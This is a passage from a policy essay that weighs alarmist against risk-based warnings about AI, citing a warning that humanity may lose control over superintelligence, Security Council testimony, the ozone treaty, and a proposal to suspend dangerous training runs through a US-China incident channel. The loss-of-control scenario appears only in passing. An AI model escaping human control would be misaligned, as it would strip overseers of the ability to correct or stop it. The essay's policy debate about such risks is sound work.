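The main objection to risk-based warnings is that governments can easily ignore them. For decades, officials have treated climate change as a risk to manage while emissions have kept rising. After Shenzhen, Trump told a reporter that he was open to "reasonable" AI regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In ordinary politics, officials weigh safety against money and often choose money. Speakers use the language of survival to avoid that trade-off. If a loss of control could kill everyone, a politely worded proposal for more testing may be the wrong response.

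The objection is serious, but it conflates how severe a speaker makes the danger sound with whether the speaker names an enemy. Alexandr Wang, who helped write the MAIM paper and now leads AI at Meta, wrote in a 22 November essay, described by VOA, that he found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. He blamed the "default path" of AI research, not China. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She is one legislator and may have already held those views, but her response shows that an alarming warning can lead to a demand for domestic limits.

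Alarm has not clearly worked better than mild language so far. Altman told the Security Council that people could lose control of the future, and the White House still refused to slow down. Ordinary rules can also be strict, as they are for aircraft and medicines. The ozone agreement, which Sears counts as a success, combined alarm about a shared danger with a specific remedy that governments could carry out and check. A warning about AI could do the same if the speaker called for severe limits on every project, including their own.

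Time is the harder problem, as it was for a halt, because a government that thinks it has only weeks cannot wait for licences and inspections. It could still suspend its own companies' most dangerous training runs the same day, tell Beijing through the incident channel, and ask China to do the same. That would be a drastic use of emergency powers, but it would give China less to fear than an attack would, provided the two governments had already decided who would answer the call.
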